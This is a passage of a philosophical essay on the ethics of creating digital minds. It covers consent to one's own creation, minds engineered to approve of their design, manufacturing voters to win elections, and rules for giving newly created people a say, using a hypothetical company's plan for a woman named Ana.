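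The rule could also exclude people who would have good lives. Suppose one possible person would be happy but would come to agree with Shiffrin and refuse on principle to endorse her own creation. The AI would have to reject her, yet it could accept the mind that cares only about stars. Over many such decisions, it would populate the world with people who did not object to how it had made them. The rule also would not help the company choose between its two plans, since the people created under either plan would be glad the company had chosen it.

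The post applies the rule to minds at single moments. Someone in the worst minute of a painful but life-saving treatment might not consent to existing in that minute. The rule would then forbid the AI to let that minute happen, even though she would be grateful for the treatment a week later. Applying the rule to whole lives avoids this, but then somebody has to decide when to ask, because a woman might be glad to exist at 20, regret it at 45 and be glad again at 70.

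Bostrom and Shulman similarly propose, tentatively, that if an AI will be able to judge its own creation, people should design and treat it so that it is likely to approve. Because the proposal covers treatment as well as design, the creators are responsible for how the AI's life goes as well as for its opinions. They add that people should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of being created. Otherwise a company could make workers who suffered constantly and believed their suffering was worthwhile.

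They also hold that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent, if it can give it, but that such consent is not always enough to protect it. The AI's creator may have engineered the consent, and a compliant mind can copy itself. Suppose that a company offers 1,000 digital workers a job with no rest and no pay beyond the cost of running them. All but one refuse. The one who accepts is unusually compliant, and she makes 10,000 copies of herself, who also accept. About 91 per cent of the 11,000 workers have now agreed to the terms, and the 999 who refused may be unable to find other work. Nobody lied to the compliant worker or altered her mind, but demand for workers like her was enough to produce an exploited class whose members had all consented.

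Bostrom and Shulman do not think it is generally wrong to design an AI with particular motives. In an earlier paper, they ask whether it is wrong to shape new minds precisely so that those minds will accept an arrangement. Many people accept that parents teach values but would object if parents genetically engineered a child to hold certain attitudes. Designing an AI differs from engineering a child in some ways. Parents can leave their child's genes alone, whereas a programmer may have to choose some set of preferences. An engineered child might also have other inclinations that conflict with the attitudes her parents chose, a conflict that a programmer might be able to avoid in an AI.

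Neither difference justifies designing people to approve of Ana's plan. The company has to give Mira some character, but it does not have to base that choice on what she will say about the company. It could make her patient or musical and leave her to form her own opinion of the plan. The lack of inner conflict is also only partly reassuring, because a person with no contrary inclinations would have nothing prompting her to question the plan.

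### Winning a vote by creating voters

Bostrom and Shulman warn that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies will have to regulate their creation or give up the simple rule of one person, one vote. Suppose Ana's plan needs the consent of a town of 1,000 adults because it would use most of their electricity. In a first vote, 400 favour it and 600 oppose it. The company then creates 201 adults who support the plan, settles them in the town and calls another vote. The plan wins by 601 to 600, although no original resident has changed their mind.

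If a larger majority were required, the company would only have to create more people. To reach two-thirds, it could create 800 supporters and win 1,200 of the 1,800 votes. Nor would it have to control what each new person thought. If its design made each one only 60 per cent likely to support the plan, it could create 1,005 people and expect to win a simple majority by 1,003 votes to 1,002.

This is harder to prevent than copies of one person outvoting everyone else, because these voters may have nothing in common except their support for the plan. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their vote with their copies. Under that rule, the plan would gain no votes if Ana made 201 copies of herself. But the company has no vote to share with the people it created.

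Refusing to let the new residents vote would treat them as inferior because of how they began. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came to exist. But they think there may be practical reasons to treat such beings differently in law. For example, a state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive for making them. This would deter the company, but it would also penalise the copies for something they did not do.

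Because digital minds might one day greatly outnumber humans, Shulman and Bostrom also consider using a similar method to protect people. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold an arrangement that is good for both groups. That may be a better cause than Ana's, but anyone who manufactures a majority can say the cause is good. The plan would be easier to defend if existing people had agreed to the arrangement before anyone created minds to support it.

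### Four rules for counting new people

One rule would give new people *no say but a guaranteed minimum of welfare*. The company can apply this rule before anyone exists, without predicting what anyone will approve of, and can't gain votes by creating supporters. The ethics of parenthood offers some support for the rule. In *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, Steinbock and McClamrock (1994) doubt that existence itself is often an injury. They instead use a principle of parental responsibility to explain why having children in very bad conditions can be wrong. At worst, the rule would create a comfortable class of people without power, whose minds the AI could alter against their will as long as they stayed above the minimum. It might also permit the quick plan, since Mira's life could be above the minimum even though the company could easily have done better for somebody else.

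Another rule gives new people *a say only over what happens after they exist*. Everyone is in this position already, since nobody chooses to be born but adults can refuse surgery. The rule would let Mira forbid the AI to copy her without having to prove that her creation was wrong. But by the time she can say anything, the company has decided what she is like and how many others there are. If the company made her too timid to refuse, the rule would help her little. It would not protect the town either, because the second vote is about the future, so the 201 new residents could take part.

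New people could instead have *a full say, with limits on creation*. They would be equal citizens, and the state would restrict those who want to create more of them. Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits by imagining that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would probably respond with quotas, or make parents pay a deposit large enough to meet the child's needs. A deposit could also pay the compensation that Shiffrin thinks creators may owe. But limits may only slow the company down. If the town's population grew by 1 per cent a year, every new person supported the plan, and nobody died or changed their mind, the company would have its majority in 19 years, which is a short time in a thousand-year plan. Whoever set the quota and decided which designs could fill it would also have great influence over later elections.

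The last rule is that *only people the plan did not create should judge it*. The company could then gain nothing by creating supporters, and the plan would still fail by 600 votes to 400. But if the plan changes who meets whom and when they have children, almost everyone may owe their existence to it after two centuries, leaving few people to judge it. To avoid this, the rule would have to exclude only people the company designed, not everyone whose birth the plan affected. Even then, the descendants of 1,000 townspeople might become a small hereditary group governing a million new people who had no vote.

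These rules work better if each applies to a different decision. Before the company creates anyone, it should guarantee more than a bare minimum of welfare, and people outside the plan should approve how many people it creates and how they are designed. Once the new people exist, each should have the same right as anyone else to refuse changes to her own mind. They should also vote on the laws they live under, so limits on creation are necessary, though imperfect. But their votes should not count as evidence that the company was right to create them.

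### Between continuing Ana and creating someone new

All four rules assume the AI can tell a new person from a continuation of Ana. On a graded view, the difference may be slight. Suppose that by year 1,000 Ana's continuation has kept only three of her memories. That year, the AI uses an old scan of Ana to create Nadia, who begins life with 50 of Ana's memories and is otherwise unlike her. If connectedness is all that matters, Nadia is much closer to Ana at 40 than the continuation is.

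Continuity gives the opposite answer, because an unbroken chain links Ana to her continuation but not to Nadia. Parfit's suggested threshold for a link in the chain is half the connections, or 2,500 of the 5,000 in the earlier example, and Nadia has only 50. But the AI could also create people with 51 connections to Ana, 52, and so on, until one reached the threshold. The company could then include the 2,500th memory if it wanted somebody to release it from its promises to Ana, or leave it out to avoid owing those promises to anyone new.

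Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether a near-exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the original person. *Existential self-determination* does not distinguish between these cases, because it treats continuing someone and creating someone as two ways of choosing which minds exist next.

That leaves out a difference that matters for consent. The day before any change to Ana's continuation, the AI can ask somebody very like her, so it can take the continuation through many small changes with her agreement. Nobody like that exists before Nadia is created, so the AI has to decide on her whole character without asking her.

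The difference between Ana's continuation and a new person disappears when Ana, at 40, makes a decision that will take effect in year 1,000. Neither can answer yet, and if authority depends on connectedness, Ana has almost none over either. Her continuation should then have at least the protection a new person would have. Ana should not be able to approve a step that would make her continuation miserable, even if the AI predicts that the continuation will be glad of it.

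Once both women exist, the AI can settle many questions without deciding how to classify either woman. Each can refuse changes to her own mind. Their claims on Ana's savings could depend on how much of Ana each continues, so one extra memory would change a claim only slightly. Neither would be a very independent judge of the plan, because the company designed Nadia and the plan has been shaping Ana's continuation for a thousand years, beginning with the cure that made her placid.
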